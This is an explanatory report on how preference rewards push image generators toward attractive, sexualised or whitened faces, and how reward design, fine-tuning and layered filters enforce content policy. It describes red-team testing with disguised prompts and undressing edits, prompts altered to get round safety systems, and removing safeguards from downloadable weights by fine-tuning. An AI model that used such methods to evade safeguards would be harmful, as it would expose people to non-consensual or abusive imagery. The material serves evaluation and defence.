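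The bias was stronger with the aesthetic wording, although the evidence for that difference is weaker (p = 0.028). The order of the tasks weakens all three results. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so some may have rated a face as attractive because they had just ranked it highly.

The researchers used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard. They matched the less attractive real photographs, with an average attractiveness rating of 34, against the more attractive AI faces, which averaged 68. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the AI faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead, equivalent to winning 67% of votes. When the real photographs were more attractive, they led by only about 12 Elo points, but the gap in average attractiveness was also much smaller, at 10 instead of 34. The researchers present the simulation as a demonstration of a vulnerability, and it doesn't measure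 how far any actual leaderboard is distorted.

Reward models have learned the same bias. Mannering and colleagues took 100 portraits and used software to strengthen or weaken 40 facial attributes one at a time, producing 16,000 pictures. They checked which edits were associated with higher reward scores. The table shows what each model's annotators had to consider and the correlation between the strength of the "attractive" edit and the reward. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

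| Reward model | What annotators had to consider | Correlation with "attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic appeal, prompt match, image quality | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Personal preference | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Aesthetic appeal, prompt match, image quality | 0.52 |
| ImageReward | Prompt match, fidelity, harmlessness | 0.30 |

Attractiveness was the strongest of the 40 correlates for every model in the table except ImageReward, for which it ranked fourth. It also ranked first for MPS, a fifth preference model, at 0.49. It was not among the top five for CLIP or the aesthetic predictor, neither of which was trained on choices between generated pictures. Since several of the preference models started as versions of CLIP, the bias probably came from the preference data.

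The editing software may have changed more than one feature at a time, so the team also scored unedited photographs with HPSv3. They still found a correlation, but it fell to 0.35.

### When the reward overrides the prompt

Mannering and colleagues also asked generators for "a photo of an unattractive face" and used ReNO to raise the HPSv2.1 score. A separate model rated the attractiveness of the results from 0 to 1. PixArt-α followed the prompt at first, with an average of 0.15, but the average rose to 0.87 after 20 steps. For SDXL-Turbo, it rose from 0.49 to 0.69. HPSv2.1 takes the prompt into account, and a better match to this prompt should have made the faces less attractive.

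As in the NSFW experiment, a feature that nobody requested raised the score, and the reward's measure of prompt match was too weak to prevent it. A customer who wants an ordinary-looking person for a health leaflet might get someone who looks like a fashion model.

The direction of such changes can depend on the reward and the subject. In a test on 300 faces with HPSv2.1, 61 changed from male to female and three from female to male. But when Abdel Magid and colleagues raised the ImageReward score of images of people at work, 39% of the women became men. This may be because, in their analysis of existing pictures, those showing the more common gender in a job tended to score higher, though pictures of men also scored higher in some jobs held mostly by women.

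Attractiveness and sexualisation are different things. For *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had women who use social media rate 1,200 pictures of people from two open generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite. They report explicit content in 22% of the pictures, even though F-Lite's developer had trained it on images considered safe for work. Prompts with traits that people often consider ugly, such as a wide nose, led to higher NSFW ratings than other prompts. A reward that favours pretty faces could therefore increase beauty without increasing nudity.

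The study also suggests that preference tuning is not the only source of sexualised pictures. Mannering and colleagues list Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large among the models without preference tuning.

### How sexual images entered a preference dataset

PickScore, the reward model with the largest effect on nudity, was trained on a public dataset. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (*Pick-a-Pic*, 2023) collected the data through a web app that let people generate pictures for free in return for sharing their choices. They recruited users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. A user wrote a prompt, saw two pictures, and clicked the preferred one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected picture with a new one, and the comparisons continued until the user changed the prompt.

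PickScore's training set contained 583,747 comparisons from 4,375 users, an average of about 133 each. Kirstain and colleagues consider it an advantage that these users, unlike paid annotators, wanted the pictures for themselves. That probably makes their choices more sincere, but it also means that a user hoping for a sexual picture would prefer the one that came closest.

To keep such material out, the researchers blocked prompts containing phrases from an NSFW list, banned users who generated NSFW content, and removed those users and any flagged prompts from the data. They acknowledged that some NSFW images remained and could bias the data.

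In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) audited the result. They drew ten random samples of 1,000 comparisons, kept the winning picture from each comparison, and used an object detector to list what the pictures showed. They found child sexual abuse material, pornography and sexualised images of women and children. Many of the prompts were harmless, such as "Japanese redhead woman", which had produced a naked person. A list of forbidden phrases can't catch such cases because the problem appears only in the picture.

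The auditors sent the identifiers of the flagged entries to the dataset's creators, who promptly took the dataset offline. Researchers have continued to use it. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) train on the first version, while *FestDPO* (2026) uses the second, with 851,293 pairs. The version number alone doesn't show whether a copy still contains the flagged images.

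The audit found forbidden material among the winning pictures, but that doesn't prove users favoured nudity. If 5% of winners and 5% of losers contain nudity, the choices don't train a reward model to favour it overall. If 5% of winners but only 2% of losers contain it, nudity predicts that a picture will win. The audit can't distinguish these cases because it covered only winners, plus one picture chosen at random from each tie.

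The app's design could still have strengthened such a preference. A winning picture stays on the screen, so one sexualised picture can beat several others in a row and enter the data as a winner each time. Kirstain and colleagues gave less weight to examples from frequently repeated prompts, which should limit the effect.

The generators that made the pictures may also matter. Users usually preferred pictures from Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 to those from Stable Diffusion 2.1. If the more popular generator also produced more bare skin, PickScore could have learned to associate skin with quality even if no user cared about skin. None of these studies tests that possibility.

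### What annotators are told

Mannering and colleagues quote Pick-a-Pic's instruction to users as "Click the image you personally prefer." That instruction gives users no reason to reject an attractive picture that breaks a rule.

*ImageReward*, by contrast, trained annotators from a professional company with a written guide, tested them before hiring them, and had inspectors check every annotation. Annotators first rated each picture for prompt match and fidelity, and ticked boxes for problems such as sexual content, violence or psychological discomfort. They then ranked the pictures, and the ranking had to agree with the ratings.

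The guide makes harmlessness an explicit criterion. If one picture fits the prompt better but is more toxic, annotators should normally rank the less toxic one higher. Nudity is acceptable when the prompt calls for art, but counts as a violation when the picture shows real people.

These instructions build a kind of content policy into the preference reward, but it isn't a strict limit. The guide lets a picture win if it clearly matches the prompt better, falls only slightly short on harmlessness, and avoids sensitive areas. When every picture for a prompt is harmful, annotators still rank them, placing the most harmful lowest. They can skip tasks that make them uncomfortable, including pornography and gore, up to a limit. This protects the annotators but may leave the reward model with fewer examples of the pictures it should learn to score badly.

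The results suggest that the instructions helped but did not solve the problem. ImageReward had the weakest link to attractiveness of the five preference models, and the link vanished when the researchers gave it a detailed caption for each picture. In the noise experiments, PickScore raised nudity more than ImageReward did. But with SD-Turbo, ImageReward also raised the NSFW rate more for women than for men, and it produced one of the strongest shifts toward White subjects. Under the guide, annotators should mark pictures that demean a protected group, but an annotator who sees a handful of pictures for one prompt cannot notice a bias that appears only across thousands of prompts.

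The two datasets also differ in more than wording. Pick-a-Pic used volunteers and their own prompts, while ImageReward used paid annotators and a varied selection of prompts from a public collection. The reward models also have different architectures. Only the face-ranking study changed the wording and kept the rest of the task the same, and it measured attractiveness, not nudity.

### Whether this applies to commercial generators

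Companies could easily have the same problem, and some reward model developers recognise the risk. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) warns that training may inherit or amplify biases in preference data. But several steps separate the experiments from a commercial product.

The companies' reward models are mostly private and may have learned from different choices. Alibaba's annotators for Qwen-Image-2.0 prioritized prompt match first and aesthetic appeal last, so attractiveness should affect their choices less than if they were asked which image they personally preferred. The reward model built from Arena votes is more worrying because public votes resemble the choices in Pick-a-Pic, although the developers may have filtered the votes.

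ReNO changes the noise to find one high-scoring picture that the generator can already make, however rare. Preference tuning changes the weights, and so how often the generator makes each kind of picture from ordinary noise. Both can follow the same reward, so preference tuning may well shift images in the same direction. The 19-point figure does not apply to it, however, because that figure is the result of 100 adjustments to an individual picture.

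Mannering and colleagues offer some evidence that the direction carries over. They fine-tuned the weights of two generators, one with HPSv2.1 and the other with PickScore, and the faces became more attractive, younger and more often female as training went on. With PickScore, non-White faces commonly became White. These models were small or old by commercial standards, and the researchers did not measure nudity. Neither study tuned a generator's weights with PickScore and counted NSFW pictures before and after, which would be a direct test.

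Filtering could prevent much of the problem, but removing unsafe prompts, as Liu and colleagues did, may not be enough. The Pick-a-Pic audit shows that generators sometimes produce a picture of a naked person from an innocent prompt, so a company has to check the pictures as well.

A company can also change the reward itself. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports fewer inappropriate pictures after training with a reward steered toward safety. Preference tuning can therefore push images toward or away from what policies forbid, depending on the reward.

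Even if tuning makes a commercial model's pictures more revealing, customers may never see those pictures, because the filter on finished pictures would block more of them. A customer who asked for an ordinary photo of a woman on a beach would get an error message. The false refusal rate would then rise while the unsafe output rate stayed low.

The experiments cover only part of what policies forbid, leaving out unauthorised likenesses and deceptive news scenes. Rewards for prompt match and realism probably push models toward both. If a prompt names an actor, a closer resemblance is a better match, and a more convincing photograph of an invented explosion is usually a better picture. This follows from how the rewards work, but no experiment here measures how large the effect is.

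### What a company would have to publish

The most useful evidence would compare the same generator immediately before and after preference tuning, with the filters switched off. The company would give both versions the same prompts and starting noise, and count how many pictures break its policy. It would need ordinary prompts as well as provocative ones, because the concern is that a harmless request leads to a forbidden picture. It should also report the results separately for women and men, since an overall average could hide a gap like the one with PickScore.

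The test would have to be large. Suppose 2% of pictures break the policy before tuning and 3% after. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 pictures from each version, so a one-point rise could easily be chance. With 10,000 pictures from each, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points and the rise would be clear.

If the rate did go up, three further disclosures would help explain why. The company could publish the instructions it gave annotators, including what they had to do when both pictures broke a rule. It could report how often winning and losing pictures in its preference data violated the policy, which would show whether annotators favoured violations. And it could report which picture its reward model scores higher when two pictures differ only in how much clothing a person wears. None of this would require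 releasing the model or the pictures.

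## Can the policy be trained into the model?

If a preference reward pushes a generator toward nudity, the company can change what the reward measures. If that works, the generator makes fewer forbidden pictures and the filters have less to catch. Research teams have cut unsafe outputs by about half or more this way, though mostly on open models that are old by commercial standards. Most of the commercial evidence comes from Black Forest Labs, the German company behind the FLUX generators.

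### Four ways to write the reward

Suppose each image gets a quality score, which can be an ordinary preference reward, and a risk score, which is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the image breaks the content policy. Asked for a beach photo, the generator can produce image A (quality 8, risk 0.20) or image B (quality 7, risk 0.01). People like A better, but by the classifier's estimate, one in five images like it breaks the policy.

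The simplest design is a weighted sum:

reward = Q − λ × risk

Here λ (lambda) is the number of quality points that a certain violation costs. With λ = 2, A gets 7.6 and B gets 6.98, so training favours A. With λ = 10, A gets 6.0 and B gets 6.9, so training favours B. The switch happens where the difference in quality equals λ times the difference in risk:

λ = (8 − 7) / (0.20 − 0.01) ≈ 5.3

That value holds only for this pair, and a larger gap in quality would need a larger λ. The company could set λ to 100 to be safe, but classifiers also assign some risk to harmless pictures. An allowed swimwear photo with a risk of 0.10 would then lose 10 points, while a photo of the same person in a winter coat, with a risk of 0.01, would lose only 1. The generator would learn to favor coats over swimwear, even in beach scenes.

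A second option is a constraint, which caps the risk instead of pricing it:

maximise average Q, subject to average risk ≤ cap

A cap of 0.05 on the risk of every picture rules out A. But training usually controls averages, and a generator can meet an average cap while sometimes making A. If it makes A with probability p and B otherwise, the average risk is 0.20p + 0.01(1 − p), which stays within 0.05 until p reaches 21%. A common way to train under a cap is to keep the weighted sum and let software adjust λ, raising it when the average risk is above the cap and lowering it when it is below. In this example λ would settle near 5.3, where A and B score the same. The company still has to choose the cap, but a 5% limit on risk is easier to debate than a penalty of 5.3 points per violation.

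A gate gives violating pictures no reward at all:

reward = Q if the picture passes the check, and 0 if it fails

If the check fails every picture with a risk above 0.05, A gets 0, however beautiful it is, and B gets 7. This gate works only if 0 is lower than the score of any allowed picture, but preference rewards have no natural zero. If an allowed picture scores −3, training will favour a forbidden one at 0, so the company has to shift the scale first or give failures a very low score. In GRPO, the generator also learns nothing from a group in which every picture fails, because all the rewards are equal. If one of four pictures passes with a 7, its advantage is +1.73 and the others get −0.58, so the generator can learn only if it sometimes makes an allowed picture.

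The last design replaces the prompt that the reward uses:

reward = match between the picture and a safe version of the prompt

If a user asks for a naked dancer, the reward might measure how well the picture fits "a dancer in costume". The company couldn't decide this case from the numbers for A and B and would have to score both pictures again against the safe prompt. The advantage is that the reward favours a particular kind of allowed picture, whereas a penalty only discourages the forbidden one. OpenAI pursues a similar aim with the safe transformations in ChatGPT Images 2.0.

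### Rewarding the safe version

*SafeDiffusion-R1* (May 2026) tests this last design on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022. It uses the encoders of HPSv2, a human-preference model, to turn texts and pictures into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The reward is higher when the vectors of a picture and a prompt point in more similar directions.

To find a direction for safety, the team encoded five safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and three phrases describing sexual content. Subtracting the average unsafe vector from the average safe one, and scaling the result to length 1, gave the safety direction v. When a prompt's vector z points away from v, the reward uses a steered vector instead:

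z′ = normalise(z + 0.5 × v)

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. The first coordinate represents the subject and the second represents safety, so v = (0, 1). Steering moves an unsafe prompt from (0.8, −0.6) to about (0.99, −0.12). The table compares an explicit picture at (0.8, −0.6) with a clothed one at (1, 0).

| Picture | Match with the original prompt | Match with the steered prompt |
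|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Clothed | 0.80 | 0.99 |

Steering reverses the order. The generator still receives the original prompt, so it learns to answer an unsafe request with a safe picture.

The team trained the model with GRPO on about 1,900 prompts for nudity and more than 7,100 harmless ones about the number, colour and position of objects. They tested it on I2P, a public set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A classifier judged 48.9% of the pictures inappropriate before training and 18.07% after. The rate for sexual content fell from 60.2% to 11.6%. The rate for violence fell from 46.3% to 17.3%, even though the unsafe training prompts mainly concerned nudity. The rate for illegal activity fell less, from 40% to 26%.

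Tuning also raised the model's score from 42.08% to 47.83% on GenEval, an automatic test of whether a picture contains the right objects in the right arrangement. Safety training probably caused little of this gain, since the harmless training prompts closely resembled those in the test. When the team trained on nudity prompts alone, the score was 44.12%, so that training at least did not lower it.

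The effect on image quality is less clear. FID, which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, worsened from 37.35 to 52.28 (lower is better). The researchers blame the synthetic pictures used in training and argue that FID is a poor guide to how good a picture looks. They may be right, but human ratings would be better evidence than the sample pictures they offer.

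The table below compares rewards and shows why the target matters. The unsafe score is a nudity detector's average, from 0 to 1, for outputs from prompts for nudity.

| Reward | Unsafe score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.99 | 90.9 |
| Match with harmless prompts, minus match with unsafe ones | 0.25 | 99.6 |
| The same, with a further 5-point penalty for unsafe pictures | 0.15 | 103.4 |
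| Penalty for matching unsafe prompts, and nothing else | 0.02 | 167.5 |
| Match with the steered prompt | 0.002 | 98.5 |

Training on the penalty alone almost eliminated nudity, but it did so by making the pictures too blurred and shapeless to match an unsafe prompt. Steering did better on safety and damaged the pictures much less.

The headline results come from more than one model. The paper's abstract also reports that detections of nude body parts fell from 646 to 15, but the 15 comes from a variant trained with only unsafe phrases as reference points. The main model had 31 detections. The variant still made inappropriate pictures 33.43% of the time on the full test.

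### A penalty while the picture forms

Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, published in October, use a weighted sum and give its weights. When a picture is finished, the reward is

1.0 × aesthetic score − 1.0 × NSFW score + 0.5 × prompt match

They train a small controller that intervenes while the picture forms, leaving the generator itself unchanged. Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes 50 steps to make a picture, and at every fifth step the controller receives a summary of the unfinished picture and an estimate of how unsafe the result will be. It then picks a strength for the intervention, from 0 (no change) to 1. Software compares the direction in which the prompt is pushing the picture with the direction of an unsafe concept, and weakens the parts where the two agree.

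The controller also receives a reward during generation whenever the estimated risk falls, minus a penalty for intervening and for moving the picture away from its original path. These intermediate rewards seem to account for most of the safety improvement. When the researchers removed them, the share of inappropriate pictures rose by 12 percentage points. Removing the final reward raised it by only 3 points but worsened FID from 15.8 to 18.4. The final reward's small effect on safety makes sense if the aesthetic score uses its usual scale of roughly 1 to 10, because the NSFW penalty then can't exceed one aesthetic point.

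On 647 unsafe test prompts, the controller cut Stable Diffusion 1.5's share of inappropriate pictures from 41% to 21%. On versions of the prompts altered to get around safety systems, it cut the share from 49% to 17%. The newer Stable Diffusion 3 improved by similar amounts. SAFREE, a method that needs no training, did just as well on the unaltered prompts with both models, so the controller's advantage is mostly in resisting attacks.

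A controller trained with a detector could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Han and Lee therefore repeated the test with a detector that was not used in training, and the share still fell from 43% to 20%.

These rates are too high for a product without filters. In random batches of 25 pictures, the worst picture in each batch had an NSFW score of 0.68 on average, and anything above 0.5 counts as unsafe. The controller is also a separate program, so anyone who runs the generator on their own computer can leave it out. The method therefore suits a hosted service better than a downloadable model.

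### Correcting only the offending region

A reward for the whole picture can change parts that had nothing wrong with them. Xing, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Focus-N-Fix*, a study by Google researchers and university collaborators, add a term that discourages this:

maximise reward(new picture) − β × (change outside the problem region)

For each training prompt, the original model and the model in training each make a picture from the same noise. A classifier scores the new picture for sexually explicit content, and a lower score means a higher reward. The problem region is made up of the pixels in the original picture that contribute most to the classifier's score. The number β sets how strictly the rest of the picture must stay the same. The correction is stored in the finished model's weights, so the model runs without the classifier or the region.

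The researchers were mainly concerned with pictures that are more sexual than the prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, tends to produce a nude torso when given the prompt "A statue of a mermaid". They chose 100 prompts that led this model to make oversexualised pictures, and had 11 people per prompt compare each new picture with the original.

| Method | Safety better | Safety worse | Prompt match or visual flaws worse |
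|---|---|---|---|
| Focus-N-Fix | 69% | 1% | 26% |
| Same reward, without the region term | 59% | 11% | 52% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers each picture during generation | 63% | 8% | 41% |

Limiting the change halved the damage to other qualities, and safety also improved, but about one picture in four still got worse in some other way. The comparison is relative, so a picture can count as better and still break the policy.

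The method depends on the problem being confined to part of the image. A bare torso meets that condition, but a fake photograph of a bombing that never happened may have no faulty region, because the scene as a whole is deceptive.

### The price of strictness

In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) put the policy into the preference data. They used a language model to simulate 1,000 users with different limits, and created 44,100 prompts with pairs of safe and unsafe pictures. For a violent prompt, the safe picture is marked as preferred if the user bans violence, and the violent one if the user allows it. They then used DPO to train an added module that takes the user's profile into account, so one generator can follow several policies.

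The team tested five profiles, from permissive (level 1) to strict (level 5), on SDXL, an open model from 2023. They used their own unsafe prompts to test for unsafe pictures and ordinary captions to test picture quality. SafetyDPO is an earlier method that applies one standard to everyone.

| Model | Inappropriate pictures | Aesthetic score | Human preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SDXL | 58.0% | 5.90 | 0.284 |
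| Level 1 | 39.0% | 6.05 | 0.302 |
| Level 2 | 32.9% | 5.80 | 0.301 |
| Level 3 | 29.1% | 5.81 | 0.301 |
| Level 4 | 15.8% | 5.69 | 0.294 |
| Level 5 | 9.6% | 5.51 | 0.287 |
| SafetyDPO | 46.5% | 5.37 | 0.261 |

Between levels 1 and 5, unsafe pictures fell by three quarters, but both quality scores also dropped, so stricter training reduced quality even for people asking for something harmless. Compared with the original model, level 5 has a lower aesthetic score but a slightly higher human preference score. Part of the improvement at level 1 may come from extra training on good pictures. SafetyDPO did worse than level 1 on every measure in the table, which shows that a poor method can reduce quality more and still improve safety less.

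Lei and colleagues left illegal content, copied intellectual property and political content out of the personal settings, arguing that these need the same limits for everyone. Such limits are harder to train into a model than a limit on nudity, because the picture may not show the relevant facts. For example, an intimate picture made with the person's consent can look exactly like one made without it. A company can instead train in a broader rule, such as no nude pictures of recognisable people, and accept the loss of some pictures that a rule based on consent would allow.

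### DALL·E 3: steering away from suggestive images

In 2023, OpenAI wanted to stop DALL·E 3 from drawing suggestive pictures from innocent prompts, such as the one about a picnic or "two men chasing a woman as she runs away". OpenAI applied its fix during generation. When a classifier rated a finished picture as suggestive, the system sent the prompt back to DALL·E 3 with a special flag, and the same classifier guided the denoising on the second attempt. The general technique, classifier guidance, calculates at each step how a small change to the unfinished picture would affect the classifier's score, and adjusts the picture slightly to lower that score. The customer could then get a more modest picture instead of an error.

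The launch version made suggestive pictures 0.7% of the time on a test set of innocent prompts chosen to provoke the problem. OpenAI does not give the earlier rate beside this figure, and it had also changed the training data and other safeguards, so the effect of guidance alone is unclear. The company planned to experiment with thresholds that would control the problem without reducing quality, which suggests it saw a trade-off here too.

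Guidance leaves the weights as they were. It also costs a second generation, though only for pictures that the classifier catches.

### FLUX.2: targeted fine-tuning and outside tests

Black Forest Labs changes its models' weights. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how the company prepared FLUX.2, a family that includes five models with downloadable weights. The largest, FLUX.2 [dev], has 32 billion parameters, and the four smaller [klein] models have 4 to 9 billion.

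Black Forest Labs first filtered pornography, several kinds of nudity and known child sexual abuse material out of the pretraining data. It then fine-tuned the models in several targeted rounds to suppress certain concepts, both in pictures made from text and in edits of uploaded photographs. The aim was to stop the models from producing non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material. The company does not publish the training objective, so it is unclear whether the method resembles any of the four reward designs.

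Black Forest Labs commissioned an outside firm, Cinder, to test the models at early, intermediate and final checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts. In some it asked for forbidden pictures directly, and in others it disguised the request or tried to assemble a forbidden picture from harmless parts. In the editing tests, it also supplied photographs and asked the models to undress the people in them or make them look younger.

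Human labellers judged the results. For non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), they considered whether the person was undressed and still identifiable. A company can train in a broader rule like this because labellers can judge both from the picture, without knowing whether the person consented.

According to Black Forest Labs, the fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% from earlier checkpoints. If an early checkpoint had produced 200 violating pictures, a 77% reduction would leave 46, more than 11 times as many as the 4 left by a 98% reduction. The small [klein] models had the fewest vulnerabilities, which is useful because the company expects them to be the models most widely run on people's own computers.

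Cinder ran the same tests on popular open-weight models from other developers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The five FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as the others. The published chart shows each model's rate only relative to the worst performer, Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0, so readers can't tell how often FLUX.2 failed. If the comparison rate were 50%, for example, a tenth of it would be 5%. Some of the models could not edit pictures, so Cinder could run only part of the test on them.

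These results are more relevant to commercial products than the experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, because the models are recent and competitive and human labellers judged the pictures. They also cover intermediate checkpoints, which few developers discuss in public. The main gap is that they don't show how much the fine-tuning worsened output on harmless prompts. Black Forest Labs cites FLUX.2's good Elo scores as evidence that safety and performance are compatible, but those scores compare finished models from different companies. The company would have to compare the same model's output before and after fine-tuning, using harmless prompts that include requests for swimwear, medical illustration and classical art.

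The company had used a similar process before. According to the model card hosted by NVIDIA, outside evaluators tested 21 checkpoints of the earlier FLUX.1 Kontext models for the same two kinds of abuse.

### When anyone can download the weights

On a hosted service, training and filters work together. Suppose a generator answers 20% of hostile prompts with a forbidden picture, and the filters miss 4% of those pictures. Users then see a forbidden picture for 0.8% of the prompts. If training cuts the 20% to 2% and the filters still miss 4%, the figure falls to 0.08%. The real benefit may be smaller, since the forbidden pictures that the model still produces after training could be the ones that filters are most likely to miss.

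Someone who downloads the weights can run the generator without any filters, so the part of the policy trained into the model is the only technical protection left. In the same example, this person would get a forbidden picture for 20% of hostile prompts without the safety training and 2% with it. Black Forest Labs supplies filters with its open models, and the licences for its most capable ones require people to use them, but someone willing to break the licence can still remove them. If a weakness emerges after release, the company can't recall every copy.

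Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further, which can weaken the protection even unintentionally. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) edited the weights of open models to remove unsafe content and then fine-tuned them on something unrelated, such as a cartoon style. At each stage, people judged the pictures generated from 50 unsafe prompts, and the table shows how many they considered unsafe.

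| Model | Original | After the safety edit | After later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 10 | 2 | 11 |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 11 | 3 | 7 |

For Stable Diffusion, this fine-tuning removed the edit's entire benefit, while other kinds of fine-tuning removed less of it. A few of the additional unsafe pictures may have been hidden before the fine-tuning, because the model's own filter blacked out seven pictures after the edit and only four after the fine-tuning. The change for FLUX.1 [schnell], an earlier model from Black Forest Labs, is small enough to be chance.

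The safety edit in this study was a quick, direct change to the weights, and the effects of several rounds of targeted fine-tuning may last longer. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to raise the expertise, data and computing power that an attacker needs. That is plausible, particularly because the company also filtered the pretraining data, which may leave less forbidden material to recover. But Cinder's tests did not measure what happens after further training, as the company acknowledges.

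Black Forest Labs has since replaced FLUX.2 with a new family, introduced in *FLUX 3* (2026). The new model learns from images, video and sound together, and the company's training summary describes its image data as "safety-filtered". The Cinder results may not hold for the new model, because both the model and its training are different.

Later training matters more for the new family because more people can do it. In October, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced a downloadable model with 5.6 billion parameters, including a base version meant for fine-tuning. Some configurations run on consumer graphics cards with 8 GB of memory, according to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). In December, Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) offered companies licences to fine-tune FLUX weights on their own products or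 visual style. A clothing retailer that fine-tunes the weights could weaken the safeguards without noticing, unless it repeats the safety tests on its own version.

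## How do filters around the model enforce the policy?

Filters have to catch the violations that training doesn't prevent. ChatGPT Images 2.0 in its standard mode made a forbidden picture 22% of the time when given prompts written to provoke violations. OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 (April 2026) and Images 2.5 (September 2026) contain some of the most detailed public figures on how many such pictures the filters catch.

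### OpenAI's three checks

In Images 2.0, text classifiers check the request first, and the system refuses it if they find a violation. A request that passes goes to the image system, where a model that OpenAI trained to reason about the content policy checks the text again, along with any uploaded pictures. OpenAI calls this a safety reasoning model. After the generator makes a picture, the same model checks it and can block it.

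The three checks use different evidence. Refusing a request early saves the computation needed to make a picture, but the first check examines only the prompt. "A statue of a mermaid" breaks no rule, so this check can't catch a bare torso that appears in the finished picture. A model that inspects only the picture may classify an unknown woman in a swimsuit as harmless, even when the prompt makes clear that she is the customer's colleague.

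A reasoning model, unlike a plain classifier, can work through a written policy and its exceptions before it decides. That should help with cases such as nudity in a medical diagram, though it takes more computation.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI likewise switched the first check from classifiers to policy checks by a language model. It also trained the safety reasoning model to consider the intent behind a prompt, and began analyzing uploads and instructions together.

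### What each check caught

To test Images 2.0, OpenAI had the generator make pictures from its hostile prompts, then worked out which ones each check would have stopped. An automated grader decided whether each picture broke the policy, using the consensus of ten judgements. OpenAI tested both the standard "instant" mode and a "thinking" mode that reasons, searches the web and can make several pictures for one prompt. Thinking mode produced so few violating pictures at first that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect more.

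The table groups the violating pictures by the check that caught them. The "prompt check" examines the wording of the request, and the "image check" is the safety reasoning model.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures made | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both checks | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the image check only | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt check only | 60 | 49 |
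| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Share of violating pictures missed | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Unsafe output rate | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In instant mode, the image check alone would have missed 87 violating pictures. The prompt check caught 60 of them, more than two thirds, even though it was the weaker check overall.

If the two checks failed independently, they would both have missed about 20 of the same pictures in instant mode (12.7% × 22.8% of 685). Both missed 27 of the same pictures, which suggests that some pictures are hard for both checks. A third check with the same weaknesses would help less than its own catch rate implies.

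### Safe transformation

Thinking mode makes fewer forbidden pictures because OpenAI trained it to change a harmful request into a harmless one, a method the company calls Safe Completions. If a customer asks for a naked picture of a named actor on a beach, the model might draw an anonymous swimmer in a swimsuit. The filters then have nothing to block, so the customer gets a picture instead of an error message.

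DALL·E 3 made a second attempt only if its first picture was suggestive. With safe transformation, the model avoids the violation from the start, which also saves the compute needed to generate a picture that would be discarded.

The benefit is clearest per 1,000 hostile prompts, counting one picture for each:

| Per 1,000 pictures | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating pictures made | 220 | 67 |
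| Violating pictures blocked | 211 | 58 |
| Violating pictures shown | 8.7 | 8.4 |

With thinking mode on, the model made 153 fewer violating pictures, but the filters also blocked 153 fewer, so the number of unsafe pictures that reached customers hardly changed. The difference between 8.7 and 8.4 is far too small to distinguish from chance in a test of this size.

In OpenAI's figures, the prompt check caught 77.2% of the violating pictures in instant mode but only 47.8% in thinking mode, and the image check's rate fell from 87.3% to 76.9%. The likely reason is that the model transforms the requests that are easiest to recognise as harmful, which the filters would also have caught. The remaining requests are harder to detect, and a disguised one would get past both the model and the prompt check. Another possible reason is that thinking mode adds its own research and detail, so the prompt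 may be a weaker guide to the finished picture. The figures do not separate the two explanations.

Multiplying a generator's violation rate by a fixed filter miss rate to estimate its unsafe output rate can be misleading. If the filters had missed 3.9% of the violating pictures in thinking mode, as they did in instant mode, the unsafe output rate would have been 0.26%, but the actual rate was more than three times as high.

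Safe transformation still has advantages. If an attacker disabled every filter, instant mode would produce a forbidden picture for 22% of these prompts and thinking mode for 6.7%. Customers are also less likely to end up without a picture. But they may not realise that the model has changed their request, and someone with a legitimate purpose may get a tamer picture than the policy requires. OpenAI does not report how many requests thinking mode transformed, or how often it did so unnecessarily.

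### Images 2.5 by type of prompt

Images 2.5 comes in two versions. OpenAI recommends Sunburst when precise editing matters most and Flare for fast, everyday pictures (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company compared both with Images 2.0 on the same set of hostile prompts and recorded whether the customer got an allowed picture, a block and no picture, or an unsafe picture.

| Type of prompt | Sunburst: allowed picture | Sunburst: blocked | Sunburst: unsafe | Flare: unsafe | Images 2.0: unsafe |
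|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
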